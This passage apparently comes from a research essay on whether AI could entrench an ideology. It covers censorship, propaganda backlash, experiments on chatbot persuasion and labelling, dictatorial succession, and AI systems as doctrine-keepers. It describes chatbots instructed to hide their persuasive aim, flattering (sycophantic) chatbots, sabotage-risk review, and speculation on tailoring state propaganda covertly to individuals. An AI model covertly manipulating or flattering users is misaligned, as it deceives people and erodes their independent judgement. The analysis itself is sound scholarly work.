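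The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language, and they judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries that have a language largely to themselves, models tended to describe governments with a less free press more favourably in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues repeated several of these tests on newer models and got similar results.

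These comparisons show which answer was more favourable, but not by how much. An answer in Chinese could be rated more favourable in every comparison and still be quite critical. People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to state media, and ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2's answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies is conclusive on its own. But the experiment with Llama 2 shows that state media text can make a model's answers more favourable, and the comparisons between countries are hard to explain by attitudes particular to Chinese speakers.

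For premise 5, this means that even a foreign chatbot may offer less of an alternative to official information than it seems to. Someone who gets past the censors and asks it a question in their own language may receive an answer drawn partly from state newspapers, with no sign of the source. This influence takes the state little extra effort because it has already published the articles for human readers. It is much less reliable than direct control, since the state can't choose the answer and the developer can change it.

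### The Amish and the people who leave

The Amish have passed on a demanding creed for more than three centuries without AI or a police force. These Christians of Swiss and German origin now live in North America, where most avoid cars, mains electricity, television and the internet. Children usually leave school at about 14, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* in 1972. Researchers on the Amish at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that at least 85 per cent of the children grow up to join the church. Stricter groups generally keep more of their children than more liberal ones.

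Separation seems to help the Amish keep their members, but it is only partial. They sell furniture to tourists, work with outsiders and can see how their neighbours live. Many teenagers try out some of that life before deciding whether to seek baptism. By then, leaving would mean giving up their trade, most of their friends and a community that looks after them when they are ill. Baptised members who leave may also face shunning, in which relatives and friends limit contact with them. It is therefore hard to tell how far young people stay because of what they don't know and how far because of what they would lose.

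People who leave also help preserve the belief of those who stay, because they take their doubts with them and the next generation grows up among adults who chose the faith. An Amish couple with six children can expect about five of them to join the church, so the community still grows quickly.

A whole country can't easily copy the Amish. With two children per couple, the number of believers would shrink by 15 per cent in each generation. If doubters stayed in the country and raised their children as doubters, only 44 per cent of the population would believe after five generations. The state could let doubters emigrate, but it might lose many of its doctors and engineers. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to prevent such losses. The Amish also rely on other Americans for advanced medicine and defence, whereas a state has to train its own scientists and soldiers, some of whom need to know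 what happens abroad.

A church or small sect could use AI to stay separate from wider society, as the Amish do. For instance, it could give its children an AI tutor limited to approved material, which might let members learn modern skills with less contact with outsiders. But the tutor would not replace the practical help members give each other, such as rebuilding a neighbour's barn after a fire, which may be a large part of why people stay.

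### Beliefs that nobody has challenged

Shielding people from other opinions may leave them unprepared when they meet one. The psychologist William McGuire compared this with growing up in a germ-free environment, where people look healthy but have no resistance to disease. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea on "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost nobody in the United States disputed, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth after every meal.

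One essay attacking a truism reduced students' average agreement from nearly 13 to below 7 on a 15-point scale. When students had first read arguments in favour of the truism, agreement still fell to just over 7. But when they had first read weak objections and replies to them, agreement stayed above 10. In further experiments, this treatment also gave some protection against objections the students had not seen. McGuire called it inoculation, after the use of a weakened germ to prepare the body for a stronger one.

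An official ideology is rarely as unchallenged as the belief that people should brush their teeth. Most people under communism had heard jokes about the party and seen empty shops, and someone who had built a career on the doctrine would have more reason to defend it than a student has to defend toothbrushing. The experiments also measured opinions within days. Still, they suggest that years of one-sided praise would prepare people poorly for a leak or a foreign broadcast, and that an authority would protect its ideology better by exposing people to weakened versions of its opponents' arguments.

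East Germany tried something like inoculation. From 1960 to 1989, its television service broadcast *Der schwarze Kanal* ("The Black Channel"), which showed clips from West German television with hostile commentary. By the end, the programme had few regular viewers, and many people had already seen the original broadcasts. Inoculation is supposed to reach people before the real argument does, and its replies have to hold up when people compare them with that argument.

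Inoculation also conflicts with the kind of censorship that worked on the Beijing students, who read little foreign news because they didn't expect to learn much from it. A government that publicly rebutted foreign reports about a massacre would protect some people against those reports, but it would also tell others that there was something to look up.

AI could reduce this conflict, because a chatbot can answer an objection only for the person who raises it, so nobody else has to hear about it. A model could also use a person's other questions to estimate which objections they were likely to meet soon, and prepare them only for those. This would work only with people who still confided in the official chatbot, because those who had learned not to discuss politics with it would meet the objections elsewhere, unprepared.

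## Resistance and backlash

Premise 5 requires that an authority can shut out or outweigh rival information without provoking serious resistance. Someone who asks the official chatbot for recipes but never mentions politics is already resisting it in a small way. An obvious objection, that propaganda and censorship backfire, groups together several responses that have different causes and do different amounts of harm.

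Suppose an official chatbot tells four people that the state pension scheme is sound. The same argument from a trusted friend would raise each person's confidence in the scheme by 10 points out of 100. Anna becomes less confident in the scheme than she was before. Boris may or may not agree with the chatbot, but he resents the lecture and refuses to sign up for extra contributions. Psychologists call this reactance, a motivated response to the feeling that someone is threatening one's freedom to choose. Clara's confidence rises by only 5 points because she remembers who runs the chatbot and discounts a source she considers biased. Dmitri wonders what the chatbot left out and looks for a banned article about the pension fund.

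Only Anna now thinks worse of the scheme than she would have if nobody had raised the subject. Clara's opinion moved less than the authority hoped, but still in the direction it wanted. Boris and Dmitri could cause trouble even if the argument convinced them, Boris because he won't cooperate and Dmitri because of what he may find.

### Corrections that strengthen a mistake

The best-known evidence for reversal comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They had people read news articles containing a misleading claim, and some versions also included a correction. One correction explained that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Conservatives who read it became more convinced that the weapons had been found. Researchers named this the backfire effect. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that the effect goes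 beyond the familiar finding that mistaken beliefs are hard to correct, because it would mean that correcting them makes them stronger.

Tom Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where it should have been easiest to find, but no correction produced it. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, they said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. But people of all political views usually moved at least part of the way towards the facts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary of the research, Flynn and Li suggest that a correction backfires only if people think of arguments against it, and most would rather not make the effort.

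Biased chatbots don't seem to cause reversals either. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from ChatGPT, some using a version with a liberal bias and others a version with a conservative bias. Members of both parties leaned towards the side their chatbot favoured.

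An authority can therefore expect few people to respond like Anna when it tells them something true. But people can accept a fact without changing their broader opinions. A citizen can believe the official figure for steel production and still think the party runs the country badly.

### Blunt and polite advice

In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied reactance to chatbots. They asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as order a burger and fries or water the garden with a hose. A chatbot then tried to change their minds. A blunt version told them what they should and should not do, while a polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative, such as a meal with more vegetables. Another version appeared to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself.

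The blunt chatbot provoked more reactance than the polite one and was the least persuasive of the three. The polite chatbot was the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The one that made slips of the tongue was in between on persuasion, and people thought it funnier and more human. The study used imaginary meals and stated intentions, so the results may not carry over to politics, where people have more at stake.

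An authority that made weekly conversations with its AI compulsory would be using the blunt approach, even if the AI spoke politely. In earlier research that Cox and colleagues review, people complied more often with a direct request if the person asking also told them they were free to refuse. A state could not honestly say this about a compulsory session.

Reactance depends on people feeling that they are losing a freedom they had. Adults who have to start spending an hour a week with an official AI would probably resent it more than people who have done so since primary school. If so, reactance would be strongest when the authority introduced the system and would weaken as new generations grew up with it. Nobody has tested this with AI, and many people who had compulsory religious lessons from early childhood still disliked them.

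### Finding out that a chatbot takes sides

Source discounting is the response to AI persuasion with the most evidence. In four recent studies, researchers told people something about an AI or its message, then measured whether the message persuaded them less.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT argued for the view of most academic economists and had instructions not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of them also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI may be biased in unspecified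 ways despite its developers' efforts.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a very short lesson explaining that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present only one side of an issue. They also told some participants which side the AI would take.

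Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label like the ones European Union law has required since August 2026. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no label, a prominent notice that they were dealing with an AI, or the same notice with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its aim of persuading them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans arguments about little-known policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

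| What people learned | Study | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| AI may be biased in unspecified ways | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23 to 28% |
| AI can have motives to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | About 48% |
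| The chatbot's instructions to persuade them | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |

People seem to care much more about what an AI is meant to do than about the fact that it is an AI. The British label added little, since 98 or 99 per cent of every group already knew they were talking to a machine. The warning about unspecified bias described an honest mistake that developers were trying to fix. Orchinik and Rand's warning made people more careful by suggesting that somebody might be using the AI to manipulate them.

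The 48 per cent figure is less certain than it looks because it averages percentages from topics on which the AI had very different effects. When the effects are averaged in points instead, the warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points out of 100, from about 8 among people who received no warning. The British result is easier to interpret, with the chatbot moving opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 6.3 points when people had read its instructions.

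Most of these people resisted by arguing. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT told them. They were also less willing to have such a conversation again, which could hurt an authority more than losing a quarter of the effect. In the British experiment, participants who read the instructions argued back more and felt cooler towards the chatbot, but were not measurably angrier. These participants also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An authority whose AI was caught hiding its purpose might therefore lose some goodwill too.

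Warnings can also change what people think of an AI without protecting them much from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. When a label warned people about the flattery, they trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again, but its advice influenced them about as much as before. Perhaps people find it harder to argue with flattery than with a claim about immigration.

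### Crude propaganda and its uses

People who live under a dictatorship rarely need a label to recognise propaganda. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Haifeng Huang tested how they respond to the crudest kind. In April 2016 he recruited 598 Chinese internet users and showed most of them one of three genuine pieces of propaganda. One was a gushing poem to Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency. Another was a furious editorial against a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the party. The third claimed that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a New Year television show that people in China had widely mocked.

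People who saw one of these had a lower opinion of the country and its government overall than people who saw none. On a 100-point scale, they were about 5 points more interested in moving abroad but about 7 points less willing to join a protest. Huang argues that only a powerful state can make everyone put up with such material, so seeing it reminds people how risky a protest would be. Lisa Wedeen made a similar argument about the cult of Assad in Syria, and Huang's experiment supports it with a randomised comparison. The television item hardly changed anyone's opinion of the government but still seemed to put people off protesting.

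This reversal of opinion differs from the kind Wood and Porter looked for, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it contradicts. Huang measured what people thought of a government after they read its extravagant praise of its leader. No group he examined became more favourable towards the government, including people who had said beforehand that China needs a strong one. But his participants were mostly young and well educated, and they answered an anonymous survey minutes after reading one text. Their answers may not show what they would do if a real protest took place nearby.

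More ordinary propaganda does not seem to have this drawback, apparently because a calm newscast gives people less to object to than a love poem to the general secretary. Pan and Shao (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that closely resembled Chinese state news and found that they moved viewers towards the government's policies for up to 48 hours, regardless of what the viewers had thought beforehand.

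*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that Nazi broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. It also reports that radio helped the party recruit members while it was consolidating its dictatorship and, once the Nazis were firmly in power, incited ordinary Germans to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities.

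These results concern the behaviour of whole districts, so they can't show that individual listeners became less anti-Semitic. People in tolerant places may have disliked what they heard and helped their neighbours more, without changing their views. Voigtländer and Voth found a similar regional pattern for Nazi schooling, which also worked best where it matched local prejudice. But radio harmed the regime's campaign in tolerant places, where schooling was only less effective.

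A broadcaster has to send everyone the same programme, including people it will repel, but an AI could withhold a harsh message from those likely to recoil from it. Experiments on tailoring messages have found small average gains, but hardly any of the messages in those experiments backfired even without tailoring. If a doctrine includes claims that many people find disgusting, tailoring might help mainly by keeping those claims from the people they would repel.

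Propaganda also causes trouble when the policy behind it changes. China defended its strict pandemic controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them in late 2022 and reversed its propaganda too. *Twisted Tongue*, a study of that reversal, found that slogans in favour of reopening were less able to deter protest because they made protesters seem justified. *Doublespeak*, a related paper, explains that such slogans also tell citizens what the central government wants, so people may feel safer protesting against local officials who haven't complied. Contradictory arguments in subtler propaganda lowered people's opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic. An AI could change its message overnight, but its users would remember what it had told them before.

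### How blocking Instagram led people to banned news

In an interview published by Stanford CIS, an internet research centre, the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains that when people notice censorship, they learn that the government has something to hide and can be drawn to seek it out, which is known as the Streisand effect. For example, when French intelligence allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopaedia article to be removed, the article became the most viewed page on the site.

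Roberts and William Hobbs studied another way censorship can spread banned information, one that doesn't depend on curiosity or anger. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people on the mainland used. Hobbs and Roberts found that 53 per cent of users who had tagged posts with a location in mainland China carried on using it, which they could do only with software that gets round the blocks. One such program rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

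The same software also gave users access to everything else the state had blocked. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from the mainland that day. Almost 80 per cent of the accounts they first followed were about entertainment or sport. They showed little interest in politics on their first day, but by the second they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Blocked pages on the Chinese Wikipedia also received about 160,000 extra views, including some on pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

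Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and some of it lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of the Twitter users discussing his death had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so the average newcomer was still less political than other users.

The censors' failure was limited. The block drove nearly half of users off Instagram during the protests, and within months the government had made the evasion software harder to use. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute and they run little risk of punishment. China had earlier slowed Google for years before blocking it, so users had time to leave gradually. Most of the Beijing students who were given free evasion software barely used it,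 probably because no one had just taken away something they used every day.

A government that suddenly cut off a foreign chatbot people used for work would risk a gateway effect. The risk would be much smaller if it blocked foreign chatbots before people came to depend on them, as China did when it began blocking ChatGPT within a few months of its launch.

### Could an AI soften its approach?

The clearest damage in these studies followed a blunt order, an absurd text or a sudden ban. The studies give little reason to expect similar damage from an assistant that is friendly, useful and only occasionally political. In the eight-week experiment, for example, users of the covert chatbot noticed a little bias but kept using it about as much as others did. Backlash is therefore a reason for an authority to avoid certain methods, but it doesn't show that all methods would fail.

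An AI could also notice when someone was getting annoyed. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare transcripts and judge how argumentative each person was, so at least some resistance shows in what people write. An official assistant could make the same judgement during a conversation, drop the subject and return to it a month later. This would work less well in a country where people fear the state, because people engaged in preference falsification would hide their annoyance along with their disagreement.

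Critics can also reply that softer messages persuade less, and some kinds do. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) examined Chinese media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and ran two large experiments. Entertaining propaganda became much more common over those years, but it did not increase engagement or emotional attachment to the government, and it put off readers who wanted serious news. The covert persuasion in the eight-week experiment was also gentle, and it hardly changed opinions.

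But a polite tone need not weaken an argument. Cox and colleagues found their polite chatbot more persuasive than the blunt one. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a review by the American think tank AEI, likewise reports that chatbots did best with calm, evidence-based conversation that acknowledged people's concerns, and worse when they tried to stir up anger. An AI can be courteous and still make many factual claims. It becomes less persuasive when it replaces those claims with jokes or mentions the doctrine only in passing. The critics' reply is therefore strongest against an AI that has to stop arguing altogether, as it might with the people who most dislike the doctrine.

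A friendly assistant also lacks the deterrent effect that Huang found, because it does not remind people that the state can force millions of them to sit through bad propaganda. An authority could combine friendly conversations on people's phones with slogans in the street, but the slogans would make it harder to forget who had built the assistant.

### When everyone knows that every assistant serves the state

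If the government controlled every assistant in a country, people would soon find out, but they couldn't switch to a neutral one. The closest evidence is the British experiment in which people read the chatbot's instructions and half of its effect remained. In the simple model of upkeep, halving the effect of each conversation from 12 points to 6 also halves the accumulated effect. If 40 per cent of the effect survives each month, the high point falls from 20 points to 10 and the low point from 8 to 4. Having the assistants talk to people twice as often would restore the average, provided the effects add up and people don't tire of the conversations.

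The discount could grow or shrink over the years. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people may get used to a disclosure and stop responding to it. But people who have caught an assistant misleading them several times may start to doubt everything it tells them about politics. No experiment has lasted long enough to show which is more likely.

Distrust may also depend on whether people have something better to compare the assistant with. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the same Airbnb host profiles, and some believed that an AI had written them. This belief lowered their trust only if they thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. The experiment didn't involve governments, but if something similar applies to political control, a state assistant would seem less suspicious in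 a country where all the sources were official, and one trusted foreign source could make people warier of the official ones.

People would also have to recognise a subject as political before they discounted the assistant's answers about it. They might distrust what it told them about a party congress but believe its account of why the local hospital had closed. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. This is reassuring in a democracy, but the same result under a dictatorship would leave people trusting the assistant about most things, including some that the regime had reason to distort.

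People would discount true statements as well. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful, and warnings about its politics still made it less convincing. If a government used every assistant to defend its doctrine, people might also doubt accurate advice from those assistants during an epidemic, when the government needed the public to believe it.

Even an assistant that convinced hardly anyone could discourage protest. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found that propaganda may control dissent more effectively through people's beliefs about its effect on others than through its direct effect on them. Citizens who privately disbelieve the assistant may assume their neighbours believe it, and so expect to be alone if they protest.

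## Whether rulers and AI systems would keep the doctrine unchanged

An official assistant could go on persuading people for decades while its owners changed what it taught. Premise 6 requires the people who run the system to keep the doctrine themselves. The Soviet Union is a discouraging precedent, because the Communist Party's own leader introduced the reforms that led to its collapse.

### Successors who lose faith

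*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or just happened to be. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China changed from within after their most ruthless leaders died. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and began moving China towards a market economy. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in both countries.

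He also thinks that Soviet party members lost their faith because they saw richer and happier societies. In a summary of his chapter for Econlib (2005), he argues that this makes it hard for a totalitarian state to secure the reliable successors it needs to last. While freer rivals exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind.

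Isolation can work for a time. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it had little contact with other countries, but its government decided to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared the foreigners. Only a world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan regards any movement towards one as the great political danger. He regards anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more.

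Caplan's account of the Soviet collapse depends on a guess about what other leaders would have done. He argued on Econlib in 2009 that communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, and in 2010 he blamed its fall there on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev". But Stephen Kotkin describes Gorbachev as a sincere socialist who pursued reform because of his beliefs. If Kotkin is right, a successor can believe in the doctrine and still understand it very differently from his predecessors.

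Caplan also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on contact with the West. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. This shift would be harder to prevent with AI persuasion, because many of these officials never believed strongly in the ideology.

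North Korea fits neither explanation well. The Kim family has kept its dictatorship for three generations, although Caplan thinks hereditary rulers are the most likely to give up dictatorship peacefully. Its current leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly went to school in Switzerland, a rich democracy. This is only one family, but contact with richer societies evidently doesn't always make an heir less committed to dictatorship.

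Even a small risk of change at each succession becomes a large one over many successions. Suppose leaders change every ten years and each new one has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the doctrine. The doctrine then has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the ten handovers in a century. If AI raised the chance at each handover to 99 per cent, the doctrine would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Stopping leaders from ageing would help less. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests they would rule for four years longer, which would mean about seven handovers in a century and a 48 per cent chance that the doctrine survives them.

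### Who persuades the persuaders

AI could make the doctrine more likely to survive each change of leader. An assistant that had talked with a future leader every day since childhood could answer doubts as they arose, and might judge better than any colleague whether that person believed the doctrine. AI could also ease Caplan's dilemma by studying foreign science for the state and passing on only the technical results, so that fewer future leaders had to go abroad.

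Somebody has to decide what the heir's assistant teaches. If the current leader decides, the heir learns the doctrine as that leader understands it, including any recent changes. If a committee of ideologists decides, its members can shape every future ruler, and they have to study the forbidden arguments to prepare the heir for them. The state could give the committee its own assistant, but then whoever instructed that assistant would have the same power over future rulers.

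Rulers may also change their minds about the doctrine if they see accurate reports on their own country and its rivals. If they instead rely on the filtered news that everyone else gets, they may keep believing in it but make worse decisions.

Accurate information doesn't always destroy belief. When a census result contradicted his theory, the president of the League of Militant Atheists blamed the believers. A doctrine that promises something rulers can check, such as higher living standards than in the West, is in more danger than one that is mainly about the afterlife. Rulers may also stop believing the doctrine but keep it because it justifies their position. They would then have little reason to preserve any part that got in their way.

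### Why rulers choose bad advisers

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a rational dictator can end up badly informed. Dictators in the model are badly informed because they choose poor advisers, who are less likely to betray them than good ones, and not because they believe their own propaganda.

In the model, a ruler is sometimes in danger of losing power and can avoid losing it by choosing a safe policy that has drawbacks. The ruler can't tell when the danger is real, so an adviser looks for warning signs. More competent advisers read the signs more accurately. But the opposition may offer the adviser a reward, which he collects only if he hides a warning and the ruler falls. If the ruler survives, the adviser is punished for lying.

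If the ruler is in danger a fifth of the time, and the punishment is as bad for the adviser as losing four times his wage, the model gives the following results for two advisers who have each seen a warning sign.

| | Competent adviser | Weak adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How often he reads the signs correctly | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the danger is real | 69% | 27% |
| Reward above which he lies | 3.2 times his wage | 14.3 times his wage |

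A competent adviser is cheaper to bribe because he can be more confident that the ruler will fall, while a weak adviser stays loyal because he doesn't trust his own judgement enough to risk punishment.

Repression makes rulers care more about loyalty and settle for less competence, because a ruler who has executed opponents can expect the same treatment after losing power. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble". Their examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to mass famine, and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Before the invasion, Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support it. He had also given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

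These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, since Egorov and Sonin chose them because the decisions turned out badly. The model also allows for a milder kind of autocracy, in which leaders spare their defeated rivals, have less to fear from losing office and can risk appointing competent advisers. Francisco Franco appointed capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after repression there had fallen sharply.

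A loyal AI adviser would remove the trade-off between competence and loyalty, because it could be highly competent and have no use for a bribe. It might also spot some of the false reporting by local officials. But accurate information would again put the ruler at risk of losing faith in the doctrine. The ruler would also have to trust the people who had trained the adviser, and the opposition could try to bribe them instead.

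### AI systems as keepers of the doctrine

An institution could avoid relying on human successors to preserve its doctrine by putting AI systems in charge of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how this might work once AI can do every task as well as a person. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, and the text records too little of their views to settle the matter. An AI, by contrast, could discuss borderline cases at length with an institution's founders and then answer questions from later generations.

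Storing such a system accurately is the easy part. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a particular point in the file, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 1 in 100 million. The institution could keep the copies far apart so that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

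A perfect copy of an AI can still change once it starts working, because it has to learn new facts and skills to be useful. If its goals are closely connected to the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning might shift them. To limit this, the institution could return its working systems to an earlier, well-tested version as often as possible. Systems whose jobs require long experience couldn't be reset as often, so less experienced systems, which would have had less chance to drift, would supervise and test them.

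To settle a difficult question of doctrine, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders and let them discuss the answer. Supervisors would check that the other AI systems intended to do whatever these copies would recommend, so those systems would not each need to understand the doctrine perfectly. That intention may be easier to verify than loyalty to a complicated set of values. MacAskill compares this to replacing the American Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could say what they had meant by the constitution.

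If some argument kept unsettling the judges, the institution could use simpler AI systems to recognise that argument and keep it from reaching them. It could also stop research in philosophy altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to. They admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

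All this assumes that the original AI has the right goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an institution that already dominates the world to find it easier to give the AI those goals, because it could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors. A state with rivals would be under more pressure to use AI that it did not fully understand.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet solved the problem of making advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Outside experts have begun to check developers' safety claims. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR found most of the evidence clearly presented but wanted more analysis in places. An AI trusted to guard a doctrine for centuries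 would have to be much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and would probably be harder to check.

The institution would also have to decide who could replace the stored original. If the rulers kept that power, a future ruler could install a different doctrine, but if they gave it up, nobody could correct a mistake in the stored version.

### Who counts as a worker?

In a hypothetical state, the founding doctrine is that the workers must own the factories. The founders leave behind an AI that has their definition of "workers" as people who live by selling their labour. A century later, machines do nearly all the work and hardly anyone earns a wage. The government asks the AI who should own the new factories.

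The AI knows nothing about this economy, so the government has to explain it. Half of the AI's copies first learn that machines now do everything the workers used to do. They may conclude that ownership should go to whoever does the work, including machines. The other copies first learn that the descendants of the old working class own nothing and live on state payments. They may decide that the doctrine was always about people without property. In the founders' time, the people who did the work also owned little, so the founders never had to say whether the doctrine was about doing the work or lacking property.

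Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs that an AI's values have drifted: its decision plainly contradicts the original values, a less informed copy rejects the decision after hearing a fair summary, or the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the order of the arguments. In this example the order does matter, which shows that there is a problem but not which copies are right. The summary test also gives conflicting results, because the same decision can be fairly summarized in different ways. A fresh copy might be appalled to hear that machines will own the factories, yet approve if told that ownership will go to whoever does the work.

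The copies of the AI could vote, and a 60 to 40 result would at least give the state one answer to apply everywhere. But that answer would add something to the doctrine that the founders never decided. One such addition might be harmless, but over several centuries many of them could produce a doctrine the founders would hardly recognise, even though no copy had changed.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their procedure may leave some arbitrariness. They suggest that a very cautious institution could choose a safe compromise, or halt technological progress to avoid unfamiliar questions. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. A state with rivals doesn't have that option, for the same reason it can't keep its future leaders in isolation.

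### When a model learns from its users

AI assistants that talk to the public would be harder to keep unchanged than a stored AI judge. Developers often use people's conversations and ratings to improve models, so an assistant can pick up opinions from its users as well as influence them. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this two-way influence can trap a whole population in a false belief.

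In one mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect measurements and consult an AI that combines everyone's current estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfidence.

Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's stated view, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group becomes stuck on a false answer if

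(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But people and models may give each individual opinion less weight as the group grows, so a large population would not necessarily get stuck.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. Each started with an opinion taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's views. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulations show what could happen if real people trusted it that much, but don't test whether real people would.

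The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages across about 740,000 conversations held with ChatGPT through another website over one year. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when the site switched to updated versions of the models, as one would expect if each update returned users' own opinions to them. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant decline. Something else may have changed at the same time as the models, and people who ask about a narrower range of subjects haven't necessarily become more certain of anything.

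This kind of lock-in would not reliably help an authority. In the mathematical model, the AI has no doctrine of its own, and chance errors in the early measurements help determine which false answer the group settles on. If people were already drifting away from the official ideology, an assistant that learned from them could spread their doubts. If they were afraid to express doubts, it would learn the approved phrases and repeat them. The authority could stop the assistant from learning from its users, but the assistant would become worse at answering the objections people actually had.

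### Rewriting the doctrine

Rulers may not want to keep the doctrine unchanged. If AI could keep millions of people believing one creed, it could presumably also convert them to another. When persuasion is slow and expensive, the public's existing beliefs limit what a new leader can do. AI that made persuasion fast and cheap would weaken that limit.

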